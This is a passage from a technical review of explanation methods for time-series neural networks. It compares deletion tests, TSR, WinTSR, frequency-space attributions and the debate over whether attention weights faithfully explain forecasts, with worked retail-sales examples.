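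| LIME | 0.482 | 0.49 | 0.944 |
| GradSHAP | 0.486 | 0.49 | 0.857 |

FIT and Dynamask each performed best in the paper that introduced them but did poorly in the paper by Jang and colleagues, where LIME outperformed both. Crabbé and van der Schaar counted the determining variable as relevant at every step, not just at the changes, which explains part of FIT's drop in performance. The remaining differences probably come from how each team trained its network and processed the scores. Anyone assessing a claim that a method designed for sequences beats LIME on artificial data therefore needs to check who chose the test.

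### NVExplain

NVExplain, one of the newer methods, is designed for forecasting. Li and colleagues at NVIDIA track how a forecaster's internal representation changes as the look-back window moves forward one step at a time. For each window, they record the embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. The distance between two successive embeddings is the semantic flow, *m*. A large distance means that the latest step changed the representation a lot.

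These distances then produce a score for each lag *j* (how many steps back a value lies) and each horizon *h*:

$$S(j,h) = \sum_{a=0}^{j-1} m_{t-1-a}\, e^{-a/s_h}$$

The exponential term makes older changes count less, and *s<sub>h</sub>* is larger for longer horizons, so distant forecasts draw on more history. Softmax then turns the scores for each horizon into weights.

The formula always gives the oldest lag the largest weight, because it takes a running total of positive terms. For example, if the three latest distances are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and *s<sub>h</sub>* is 2, the terms are 0.50, 0.12 and 0.15, and the running totals are 0.50, 0.62 and 0.77. But the published map for weather data puts most of the weight on recent lags. The software presumably numbers the lags differently or leaves out the running total.

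Either way, the scores for a given horizon do not depend directly on the forecast for that horizon. The differences between horizons come from the decay that Li and colleagues built in. They present the smoothness of their map as an advantage over TimeSHAP's scattered map, but a smooth formula would produce a smooth map whatever the model did.

The optional second stage is a version of LIME that makes more realistic altered copies of the window. It builds them from blocks of consecutive values and changes the strength of the window's cycles, so the copies keep much of its continuity and seasonal pattern. This addresses the complaint about impossible fill-in values. The stage then fits a short linear formula for each horizon.

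Li and colleagues tested both versions on MOMENT, a pretrained forecaster, with a 512-step window and 72 horizons. They replaced the highest-scored lags with the average of the data. A horizon passed if this changed the forecast by more than a minimum amount, and by clearly more than replacing random or low-scored lags did. The table gives the percentage of horizons that passed.

| Method | ETTh1 | Exchange rates | Influenza | Weather |
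|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVExplain, semantic flow | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |
| NVExplain with linear formulas | 96.8 | 59.9 | 50.6 | 72.1 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| Attention weights | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
| Random scores | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |

Semantic flow won or tied on three of the four datasets and was much faster. On the weather data it took 15 seconds, against 133 for TimeSHAP and 259 for integrated gradients. Adding the linear formulas made the results worse on every dataset, which Li and colleagues attribute to strongly non-linear behaviour that a linear formula cannot match.

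The comparison omits an obvious baseline, a fixed rule that ranks the latest lags highest without using the model. Recent values often matter most in these data, so such a rule might pass many of the same horizons. Until someone tests it, it is unclear how much of NVExplain's high pass rates comes from what it learned about MOMENT and how much from the assumption about forecasting built into its decay.

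The method is also more limited than competing ones. It needs access to the model's embeddings, and its semantic-flow scores have no sign and apply to whole time steps rather than individual variables. A shop could learn that last Saturday mattered for next Saturday's forecast, but not whether the sales or the promotion made it matter.

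## Do post-hoc explanations find the inputs that matter?

FIT and Dynamask each did best in tests run by their own designers, but LIME beat both when another team repeated one of those tests. Such reversals are possible because researchers have no correct explanation of a neural network's prediction to compare against. Instead, they either build artificial data in which they choose which cells carry the signal, or delete cells from real data and measure how much the prediction changes.

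### Deleting inputs and keeping them

Comprehensiveness is the change in a forecast when someone deletes the top-scored cells. Sufficiency is the change when someone keeps only those cells and deletes all the others. For a forecaster *f* and a window *X*, the two measures are

$$\text{Comp}_k = \big|f(X) - f(X_{\setminus 1:k})\big|, \qquad \text{Suff}_k = \big|f(X) - f(X_{1:k})\big|$$

where *X*<sub>∖1:*k*</sub> is the window without the top *k* percent of cells and *X*<sub>1:*k*</sub> is the window with only those cells. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose the shop's forecast for next Saturday is 150 units, and two explanations each name two cells as the most important.

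| Top-scored cells | Forecast without them | Comprehensiveness | Forecast from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next Saturday's promotion, last Saturday's sales | 112 | 38 | 141 | 9 |
| Today's till transactions, the month | 146 | 4 | 103 | 47 |

The promotion and last Saturday's sales do better on both measures, but the measures can also disagree. If the shop records a price cut with every promotion and the model uses both inputs, deleting only the promotion may leave the forecast at 147, because the price cut still indicates a promotion. The comprehensiveness is then only 3, even though the model uses the promotion.

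Deleting a cell means replacing its value, and the replacement can distort the test. Ozyegen and colleagues point out that zeros work for removing words from a text but are unsuitable for a forecasting model. Zero sales are a real value, and a model may have learned to associate them with a closed shop. An average is safer but can still create a window unlike any in the training data, such as a promotion day with ordinary sales. The forecast may then change because the window is unusual, and the test would count the change as proof that the cell mattered. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model after each deletion, but then they are testing a new model, as in the Palermo study.

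Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, add that deleting a fixed number of cells ignores how the scores are distributed. One method may put 90% of its total score on ten cells and another only 12%, so deleting ten cells for each method doesn't compare them equally. They therefore delete as many cells as it takes to remove a given percentage of the total score.

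### Seventy datasets with known answers

Ismail and colleagues generated 70 artificial datasets for sorting cases into two classes. Each case is a grid of cells, with 50 variables and 50 time steps. The background values come from seven kinds of process, including pure noise, waves, and series in which each value depends on the one before. In most of the datasets, the researchers then added 1 to a block of cells in one class and subtracted 1 from the block in the other. Across ten designs, the block can sit in the middle or move from case to case, and it can cover most variables for a few steps or a few variables for most steps. In two designs, only the block's position reveals the class.

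They trained LSTMs, Transformers and temporal convolutional networks, which slide learned filters along the series, and reported results only for models with accuracy above 95%. They tested ten explanation methods in two broad groups. The gradient methods included integrated gradients and two fast approximations of SHAP. The perturbation methods replaced or shuffled cells, and one method estimated Shapley values from random orderings. They did not test LIME, and they used randomly shuffled scores as the baseline.

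Because the data were artificial, the researchers could fill in deleted cells using the process that had generated the data, which kept the altered cases similar to the training data. They also measured precision and recall, weighted by score. If the top cells' scores total 10 and cells in the block account for 4 of that, precision is 0.4. If the scores of the remaining cells in the block total 2, recall is 4 out of 6, or 0.67.

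Most combinations of network and method failed. Typically, a method found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every variable in them, including those that carried no signal. In the shop's attribution table, the whole column for last Saturday would have high scores, so a manager still could not tell whether the sales or the promotion mattered. In the tests of FIT, gradient methods often made the opposite error, finding the right variable but too many time steps.

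The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method did. For LSTMs, deleting cells in the order of any method's scores reduced accuracy about as much as deleting them in random order. The shape of the data also mattered. When an ordinary image network received the same cases, the scores identified the right cells. The scores also worked when a temporal network received a handwritten digit as a single series of 784 values, but not when it received the digit as 28 variables over 28 steps. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to distinguish time from variables when the input has both, and they leave the exact mechanism open.

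One of their findings casts doubt on deletion tests in general. In most cases, the methods whose top-ranked cells caused the steepest drop in accuracy when deleted had the lowest precision and recall. So a method can do well on a deletion test while mostly selecting the wrong cells, perhaps because deleting a few of its top cells is enough to disrupt the prediction.

Testing explanations against cells known to carry the signal also has a flaw, as Ismail and colleagues acknowledge, because a network may need only some of those cells. If it classifies correctly from 50 cells of a 900-cell signal block, an explanation that marks only those 50 is faithful but has low recall. Low precision is stronger evidence of a bad explanation, because the cells outside the block contain nothing that separates the classes.

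### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Since the methods were good at finding time steps, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score the steps and the variables separately. Their procedure, Temporal Saliency Rescaling or TSR, works on top of any method that gives a score to each cell:

1. Compute the method's table of scores for the original input.
2. For each time step, set all variables at that step to zero, compute the table again, and add up the sizes of the changes in all its cells. The total is the step's time relevance.
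3. For each step with a time relevance above a threshold, set one variable at a time to zero, compute the table again, and add up the changes in the same way. The total is the variable's feature relevance at that step. At all other steps it is zero.
4. Multiply the two numbers to get the cell's final score.

Suppose that blanking last Saturday changes the table by 8 in total and blanking last Friday changes it by 1. With a threshold of 2, every cell for that Friday gets a score of zero. If blanking Saturday's sales changes the table by 5 and blanking its till transactions changes it by 0.5, those two cells get final scores of 8 × 5 = 40 and 8 × 0.5 = 4. The original method might have given them nearly equal scores.

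The table gives results for a temporal convolutional network on two designs, one with the block in the middle and one with a moving block. The figures are areas under the precision and recall curves, where higher is better.

| Method | Middle block, precision | Middle block, recall | Moving block, precision | Moving block, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
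| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| Plain gradient with TSR | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

TSR improved the plain gradient on every measure and put it ahead of the other methods, but the plain gradient had scored low to begin with. In the standard version of these designs, the block of informative inputs covers more than 35% of the cells, so even random scores should have a precision of roughly 0.35, if the area under the precision curve can be read as an average. The improvement was clearer in pictures of the scores than in the measures.

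TSR did not help SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP. Both add random noise to the input, and Ismail and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's noisy gradients are a poor basis for the rescaling. The table then probably changes from run to run even when nobody blanks a cell, which would hide the changes that TSR measures.

The procedure is also slow. With 50 steps and 50 variables, the base method has to run up to 2,550 times for one explanation, or 300 times if only five steps pass the threshold. A faster version, which blanks each variable once over the whole series, needs 100 runs but assumes that a variable's relative importance is the same at every step.

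### WinTSR

TSR measures how much an explanation changes when a cell is removed, but users care how much the prediction changes. *WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025; first released in December 2024) measures the change in the prediction instead. It replaces all variables at one time step with random values, records how much the forecast changes, and repeats this for every step. It then does the same for each cell and multiplies the cell's effect by the normalised effect of its time step. It does not need a second explanation method. For iTransformer, a Transformer forecaster, WinTSR took 6.3 minutes and TSR took 1,002 minutes.

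The multiplication can give low scores to inputs that matter when their effects cancel. If next Saturday's promotion raises the forecast by 14 units and a holiday on the same day lowers it by 14, replacing all of that day's inputs might leave the forecast unchanged. Both cells would then get a score near zero. The scores also have no sign, so the shop could not tell from them which of the two raised the forecast.

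Islam and Fox compared WinTSR with ten other methods on five models, including DLinear and a forecaster built on a language model. They used three datasets. On two of them, the models forecast the next 24 hours of electricity use or road traffic from the past 96 hours. The third was for classification, and the models used 48 hours of hospital records to predict whether a patient would die. The table gives the results for iTransformer, the most accurate of the five models. The scales of the two forecasting datasets are not comparable.

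| Method | Electricity, comprehensiveness | Electricity, sufficiency | Hospital, comprehensiveness | Hospital, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinTSR | 12.7 | 14.5 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Feature ablation | 10.7 | 16.3 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.1 | 24.8 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| TSR | 7.7 | 16.4 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Dynamask | 3.9 | 20.5 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Integrated gradients had the highest comprehensiveness on electricity but the worst sufficiency in the comparison for that model. Deleting the cells it ranked highest changed the forecast greatly, but those cells alone could not reproduce it. TSR showed the same pattern on the hospital data. Reporting only one of the measures could have made either method look best.

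Feature ablation, which replaces one cell at a time and records how far the prediction moves, came second overall. It is about the simplest post-hoc method, and it beat Dynamask, Extrmask and several other recent designs. The comparison probably favours feature ablation and WinTSR, because both compute their scores by replacing cells and the test also evaluates them that way. Even so, a developer should try feature ablation before a more elaborate method.

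### When no single step holds the signal

Scoring individual cells is based on the assumption that the information is in particular cells, but a forecaster may rely on the weekly rhythm of sales, which is spread over all 90 days. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, tested integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity with its activity for a reference input. All four failed when the class depended on a hidden property such as the dominant frequency.

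The longer journal version, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), describes ten experiments on simulated series. In four, the class depended on a distinctive shape that filled a fifth of the series. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, starting point or height of the waves that made up the series. A convolutional network correctly classified 96% of the frequency cases and nearly 100% of the height cases, so it had learned these properties. But the scores were uninterpretable because they spread over the series and didn't show that frequency was the reason.

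The paper recommends comparing several methods. If they all highlight the same segment, the model is probably responding to a shape there. If the maps make no sense, a counterfactual may help. This is a similar series that the model puts in the other class, so a reader can see how the two differ. Developers who already suspect that frequency matters can also compute it beforehand and give it to the model as an input, which then gets its own score.

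Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, reply that the existing methods can stay as they are if they explain the model in different units. Let *F* be a transformation that someone can undo, such as the Fourier transform, which turns a series into the strengths and positions of its waves. They place the reverse transformation in front of the trained model *M*:

$$z = F(x), \qquad M'(z) = M\big(F^{-1}(z)\big)$$

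The new model *M′* takes frequencies as input, turns them back into a series and passes that to *M*. The output is the same as before and no retraining is needed, but LIME, SHAP or a gradient method applied to *M′* now scores each frequency.

Another of their five spaces uses the differences between neighbouring steps. Sales of 100, 104, 104 and 130 become 100, 4, 0 and 26, and a running total restores the original. Zero then means "no change", so it is a more natural fill-in value than zero sales. A third space shifts the series so that its lowest value is zero, which suits data from appliances that are often switched off.

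Rezaei and Liu tested nine methods on eight classification datasets. They deleted every input with more than a negligible score and counted how often the predicted class changed. These are the results for DeepLIFT on one network:

| Dataset | Time | Frequency | Differences | Lowest value at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine noise (FordA) | 52% | 97% | 51% | 51% |
| Heartbeats (ECG5000) | 4% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
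| Household appliances (ElectricDevices) | 100% | 98% | 99% | 67% |

The best space depends on the data, as one would expect if engine faults show up in the pitch and heart problems in sudden changes. The 51–52% on engine noise is close to chance, and could arise because the network assigns every blanked series to the same one of two classes.

The test doesn't limit how many inputs are deleted, so an explanation that marks every input could pass. Rezaei and Liu therefore also measure how concentrated the scores are, on a scale where 1 means that one input gets all the credit. On engine noise, concentration rose from 0.58 in time to 0.92 in frequency, so the better result came from fewer inputs. The improvement did not hold for every network. With a second network, deleting the inputs that DeepLIFT marked changed none of the engine-noise predictions in any of the spaces, while integrated gradients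 improved from 42% to 90%.

*Explaining time series models using frequency masking* (2024) also works with frequencies, and masks them instead of time steps. For a shop, the most useful of Rezaei and Liu's spaces would be the one that splits a series into components such as trend and seasonal cycles. They tried it only on artificial data, since none of their real datasets had suitable trends or cycles. The components add up to the series, so a gradient method gives them all similar scores. To correct this, Rezaei and Liu multiply each component's scores by the effect of deleting it.

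### Tests on forecasters

A few studies have tested explanations of forecasts directly. *Series Saliency* (2020) tests its method, which learns a mask over the input window, on an autoregressive model of order 50 that forecasts electricity use from only the last 50 values. The scores were distinct within those 50 steps and uniform over the 250 steps before them, which correctly separates the steps the model can use from those it cannot. This is a modest test, because finding which steps a model can use is easier than determining how much each one contributes. The exact contributions are also known in a linear model of this kind, so a stricter comparison would have been possible.

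Ozyegen and colleagues adapted deletion tests to forecasting with two measures. The area over the perturbation curve for regression (AOPCR) deletes the top cell, then the top two, and so on up to ten, and averages the change in the forecast. The ablation percentage threshold (APT) is the share of cells that must be deleted to move the forecast by 10%, for example from 150 to below 135. A lower APT is better.

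The comparison included SHAP, random scores, and omission, which replaces one cell with the variable's average and records the change in the forecast. The models forecast 12 steps ahead. The table covers cells that raised the forecast in the electricity data, where consumption is scaled from 0 to 1. Random scores had an AOPCR of about zero throughout.

| Forecaster | AOPCR, SHAP | AOPCR, omission | APT, SHAP | APT, omission | APT, random |
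|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.114 | 0.086 | 14% | 13% | 52% |
| Boosted trees | 0.071 | 0.063 | 35% | 48% | 73% |
| Plain network | 0.001 | 0.003 | 64% | 88% | 99% |

Both methods clearly beat random scores for the LSTM and the trees, so they found inputs that moved the forecasts. SHAP did better than omission for the trees on both measures. For the LSTM, the better method depends on the measure, and Ozyegen and colleagues prefer omission because it is simpler and needs less computation. For the plain network, by far the worst forecaster, they conclude that omission failed but that SHAP still found the important inputs. Only the APT scores in the table support this, with 64% for SHAP against 99% for random scores, because both methods have an AOPCR close to zero.

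The test replaces deleted cells with random values of the same variable, regardless of the neighbouring values. SHAP usually does much the same when it computes its scores, so the test cannot reveal errors caused by impossible combinations of values.

The most recent forecasting test, *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, September 2026), uses retail data. Kechyn trained one convolutional network on all 174,685 product series from Favorita to forecast 16 days from the past 90 days of sales and promotions.

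Kechyn first added up SHAP scores within groups of inputs, such as all promotion days, but the totals could fall to almost zero when a group had few cells or when positive and negative scores cancelled. As a result, the network seemed to ignore promotions for products that were nearly always on promotion. Kechyn's alternative starts from neutral input values and replaces them with the real values one group at a time. Each group's contribution is the resulting change in the forecast, so the starting forecast and the contributions add up exactly to the final forecast.

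Kechyn acknowledges that the credit each input gets depends on the order in which the inputs are revealed. In the earlier example with two inputs, last Saturday's sales would get 10 units if the analyst revealed them first and 30 if the analyst revealed them after the promotion. Kechyn's method reports one of these figures instead of the Shapley average.

To test faithfulness, Kechyn drew 30 series at random and ranked the input positions by importance. The deletion test masked positions from most to least important and measured how far the forecast moved. The insertion test started from a blank input, restored positions in the same order and measured how quickly the original forecast returned. Kechyn compared the resulting curves with those for a random order.

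| Test | Average gap to random order | Standard deviation across series | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the ranking were no better than random on average. The two p-values stayed below 0.001 and 0.01, respectively, when Kechyn repeated the tests with five different random draws of SHAP's background cases. The ranking therefore reflects something the network does.

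The results vary by product. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the insertion gap would be negative for about a quarter of the series, so a random ranking would have done better on those. Kechyn warns against assuming that each series has an equally good explanation. A random ranking is also a weak baseline, and neither Kechyn's comparison nor NVExplain's includes a fixed rule that ranks the latest days first.

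The use of SHAP's background cases also suggests that the ranking came from SHAP scores. If so, the tests support those scores more directly than they support the group contributions the shop would read.

The scores were clearly higher on promotion days for only some products. Among 40 series with promotions on 15–85% of days, the median score on promotion days was about the same as on other days, and only about 20% of the series had scores more than twice as high on promotion days. This is consistent with the accuracy results, where adding the promotion input reduced the network's error only from 0.6137 to 0.6102. Promotions may have mattered so little because the network received past promotions but not planned ones. A network that received planned promotions would probably use them more.

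### From classification to forecasting

Only one of these studies ran the same methods on both tasks. Islam and Fox ranked 11 methods by combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over the models. ContraLSP, like Dynamask, learns a mask.

| Method | Electricity (forecasting) | Traffic (forecasting) | Hospital (classification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinTSR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature ablation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
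| TSR | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| ContraLSP | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Dynamask | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The top two methods and the last-place method carried over, but the middle of the ranking did not. Someone who chose ContraLSP for its result on hospital records would have got one of the worst methods for traffic. Classification results are therefore useful for ruling out weak methods, but much less useful for choosing among the rest.

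The faults that Ismail and colleagues and Schröder and colleagues found, however, probably also occur in forecasting. They concern how methods score the input, and forecasters use the same kinds of networks on the same kinds of tables, even though they predict a number instead of a class. Forecasters also depend on trends and seasonal cycles, which scores for individual cells fail to show.

The forecasting tests so far were poorly suited to showing whether a method credits the right variable. The electricity and traffic data of Islam and Fox have five variables, four of which are calendar fields, and Kechyn's network reads two. In both cases the series' own recent past carries most of the information, so a method can score well by finding the right hours or days, which the methods in the 70 datasets already did well. The Rossmann data, with ten variables, are a harder test, but a deletion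 score there cannot show whether a method credited the right variable or another one from the same day. Showing that requires a forecaster trained on many variables with known effects. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues came closest when they tested WindowSHAP on artificial data, but they scored whole days and whole variables instead of single cells.

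## Do built-in weights show what the forecast used?

Built-in explanations need the same tests as post-hoc ones, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue. Lim and colleagues mostly judged the Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights by whether they looked sensible. The network's equations give several reasons why a variable or day with a small weight could affect the forecast a great deal, and why one with a large weight could hardly affect it.

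### Influence that the weights miss

The network computes a day's selection weights from all of that day's variables together. A variable can therefore affect the forecast by changing the weights of the other variables, even when its own weight is small.

A tiny invented version of the network represents each variable by one number instead of 240. For last Saturday, the processed values are 130 for units sold, 90 for till transactions and 0 for the promotion. Without a promotion, the scores that go into softmax are 3, 1 and 0, in the same order. With a promotion, the scores for units sold and transactions swap, because the network has learned to give less weight to sales that a promotion inflated.

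| Last Saturday | Weight on units sold | Weight on till transactions | Weight on promotion | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 120 |
| Promotion | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 91 |

The promotion changes the mixture by 29 units, but its weight is 0.04 in both rows, so ranking the variables by weight would put it last. The static inputs can have a similar hidden effect, because the context vector *c<sub>s</sub>* also helps set these weights.

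The LSTM then mixes the days. Suppose that Thursday's mixture was 60 and Friday's was 80, and that the LSTM sets each position to half of its own day's mixture plus half of the previous position's value. Starting from zero, Thursday's position holds 30, Friday's holds 55, and Saturday's holds 87.5 without the promotion or about 73 with it. If the attention weights on the three days are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the attention result is 78.5 without the promotion or about 67 with it.

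Saturday supplied less of this result than its 80% attention weight suggests, because half of what Saturday's position holds came from earlier days. Saturday's own mixture enters the result with a factor of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, Friday's with 0.25 and Thursday's with 0.175, so Saturday's share of these factors is 48%. In the full network, a skip connection adds each day's own mixture back after the LSTM, which raises that share. A trained LSTM can also carry information over far more than three days. The attention chart shows neither effect.

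Finally, the attention result passes through gates before reaching the forecast. In the example, the promotion moved the attention result by about 12 units. With a single gate at 0.9, about 10.5 of those units reach the forecast, and with the gate at 0.05, only 0.6 do. The charts of variable weights and attention weights are identical in both cases. The gate values are numbers inside the network, so a developer could publish them next to the weights, but Lim and colleagues did not.

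Softmax causes a different problem, because it forces the weights in each group to sum to one. Lim and colleagues therefore list a weight of 1.000 for the only static input in three of their datasets, and it would get that weight even if the later layers ignored it. The problem also affects larger groups, though less obviously. In the volatility data, the five calendar inputs known in advance have weights that sum to one whether the calendar explains much of the market's volatility or almost none of it.

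### The dispute over attention

Researchers in language processing had already begun debating whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify texts and answer questions about them. Most of these networks run an LSTM over the text in both directions before applying attention, so they combine information from different words before weighting it, much as the Temporal Fusion Transformer does with information from different days.

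Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which show how much the output changes when one word is deleted. They used Kendall's *τ* to quantify agreement. It is the share of word pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranges below cover the two classes in each task.

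| Task | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | No mixing of words: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, acute or chronic anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

The last column comes from a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention. Agreement was much higher for this network, which suggests that the LSTM lowers agreement. After an LSTM, the weight on a word applies to a state that every other word may have influenced.

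Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth about what a network used either, and that many irrelevant words could add noise to *τ*. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and on nearly all the datasets those two agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

They also expected different weights to produce a different output. They shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, kept everything else in the network fixed, and found that the output often barely moved. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. The main exception was hospital notes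 that the network classified as showing diabetes. A few telltale words probably decide those cases, so moving the weights away from them changed the prediction.

This mixing makes it easier to find different weights that give similar results. Suppose an LSTM has spread the sales history so evenly that three positions hold 84, 82 and 80 units. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 83.4 units, and the same weights in reverse order give 80.6. A manager would draw opposite conclusions from the two weight charts about which day mattered, although the results differ by less than 3 units.

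Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the inputs to the attention step, regardless of how the network had processed the words before that step. In trained text classifiers, they set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In networks that apply attention to sentences, setting the highest weight to zero left the class unchanged in more than 80% of cases.

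They then ranked the items by importance in several ways and, for each ranking, removed items in order until the class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by gradients did better. For every model with a mixing step before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

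The amount of mixing mattered here as well. In networks with a recurrent layer, the decision often didn't change until most of the items had been removed. It changed sooner in networks that mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and soonest in networks with no mixing. In the networks with no mixing, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. The Temporal Fusion Transformer has an LSTM over the whole window, so it resembles the networks in which attention did worst.

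Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results of Jain and Wallace but object to the argument from alternative weights. The alternative weights came from a separate search for each text, detached from the part of the network that normally computes them, so nobody had shown that any trained network would produce them. They add that a second explanation for an output does not make the first one false. To put the question on a firmer footing, they propose four tests:

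1. Give every word the same weight and retrain. If the network does just as well, its attention weights are not worth interpreting.
2. Train several networks from different random starts and see how much the weights vary anyway.
3. Insert the trained weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately, and see whether they help it.
4. Train a complete second network to make the same predictions with different attention weights.

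The equal-weights test ruled out some of the original datasets. On news articles, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is at best 1, was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Learned weights helped more on diabetes notes, raising the score from 0.706 to 0.775. The Temporal Fusion Transformer has passed a similar test, since it forecast worse when Lim and colleagues replaced its attention with a fixed learned table, but this does not show that the weights are right for any one forecast.

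The attention weights were stable across eight random starts for short film-review sentences but varied widely for hospital notes from patients without diabetes. Tomioka and Yoshimura found similar variation in the Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights in some electricity markets. Two networks may really use different inputs, so this variation does not prove that the weights are unfaithful. But a weight describes only one training run, so if a shop retrains its model every month, a change in the weights does not necessarily mean that its customers have changed.

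The LSTM network's weights did help the simpler network. On diabetes notes, the simpler network's F1 score was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM network's weights. This shows that these weights mark words that are informative about diabetes, which is not quite the same as showing how the LSTM network reached its own prediction.

To build the second network for the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it to minimise

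$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here *ŷ<sub>a</sub>* and *ŷ<sub>b</sub>* are the predictions of the new and the original network, and *α<sub>a</sub>* and *α<sub>b</sub>* are their attention weights. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. KL is the divergence that FIT also uses, and a larger *λ* pushes the weights further apart. On film reviews, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with the original's 0.902, and its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. But its attention weights were at a distance of 0.405 from the original's, where the maximum is about 0.69.

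Complete networks can therefore have different weights and make nearly the same predictions, although the weights differed less than in the text-by-text search. The simpler network usually performed worse with weights from networks trained this way than with the original weights, with an F1 score of 0.700 compared with 0.905 on film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether a reader wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that anyone hoping for the single faithful explanation should be cautious.

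### Masking the attention of a forecaster

All three papers tested language models, but *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) applied Serrano and Smith's masking test to a forecaster of the same name. The model predicts the next measurement in irregular records, such as those from intensive care, where nurses may record a heart rate every few minutes and a laboratory may test the liver once a day.

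For each variable, CVTA keeps only the latest value, the time since that measurement and the slope between the last two measurements. One attention step takes a weighted average over the variables' latest values, and a parallel step does the same with their slopes. The forecast adds the two results to the variable's latest value:

$$\hat{y} = x + \hat{y}_{\text{recent}} + \hat{y}_{\text{slope}}$$

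No LSTM runs before the attention, so each weight applies to a single variable's own data. The main suspected cause of unreliable weights in the language studies is therefore absent here.

Joshi and Hauskrecht tested attention weights on intensive care records with 37 variables. For each forecast, they set the three largest weights to zero, rescaled the rest and measured the error again. They repeated this with the three smallest weights. Masking the largest raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, to nearly 20 times its normal value of about 0.0023, while masking the smallest changed it by about −0.00001. They take this as evidence that the weights are faithful.

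The effect varied a great deal between the variables being forecast. The figures below are mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

| Forecast variable | Normal error | Three largest weights masked | Three smallest weights masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 1.52 | 199.62 | 1.51 |
| Breathing rate | 1.71 | 60.32 | 1.71 |
| Blood acidity (pH) | 0.37 | 5.05 | 0.37 |
| Lactate | 4.66 | 8.58 | 4.68 |
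| Troponin I, a marker of heart damage | 63.79 | 75.94 | 64.02 |

For troponin I, removing the three variables with the most weight raised the error by only 19%.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than general faithfulness. Removing weights already close to zero can hardly change a weighted average, so the result for the three smallest was nearly certain in advance. Masking the three largest can make the remaining weights unusually large, because they are rescaled. In one forecast of a patient's creatinine, which indicates how well the kidneys work, the top three variables held 91% of the weight shown. Masking them would multiply every remaining weight by about 11, and some of the extra error may come from weights unlike any in training. A comparison with three random variables, or with the three that gradients rank highest, would have been more informative. Serrano and Smith found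 attention's weakness through such a comparison.

The test also leaves out the latest value, which enters the forecast without passing through attention. In the creatinine example, the latest value was 8.89 and the forecast was 9.34, so the attention steps account for only the difference of 0.45. Creatinine itself had a weight of 0.84 in explaining that difference. This bypass is less harmful than the gates in the Temporal Fusion Transformer, because a reader can see exactly how much each part adds to the forecast.

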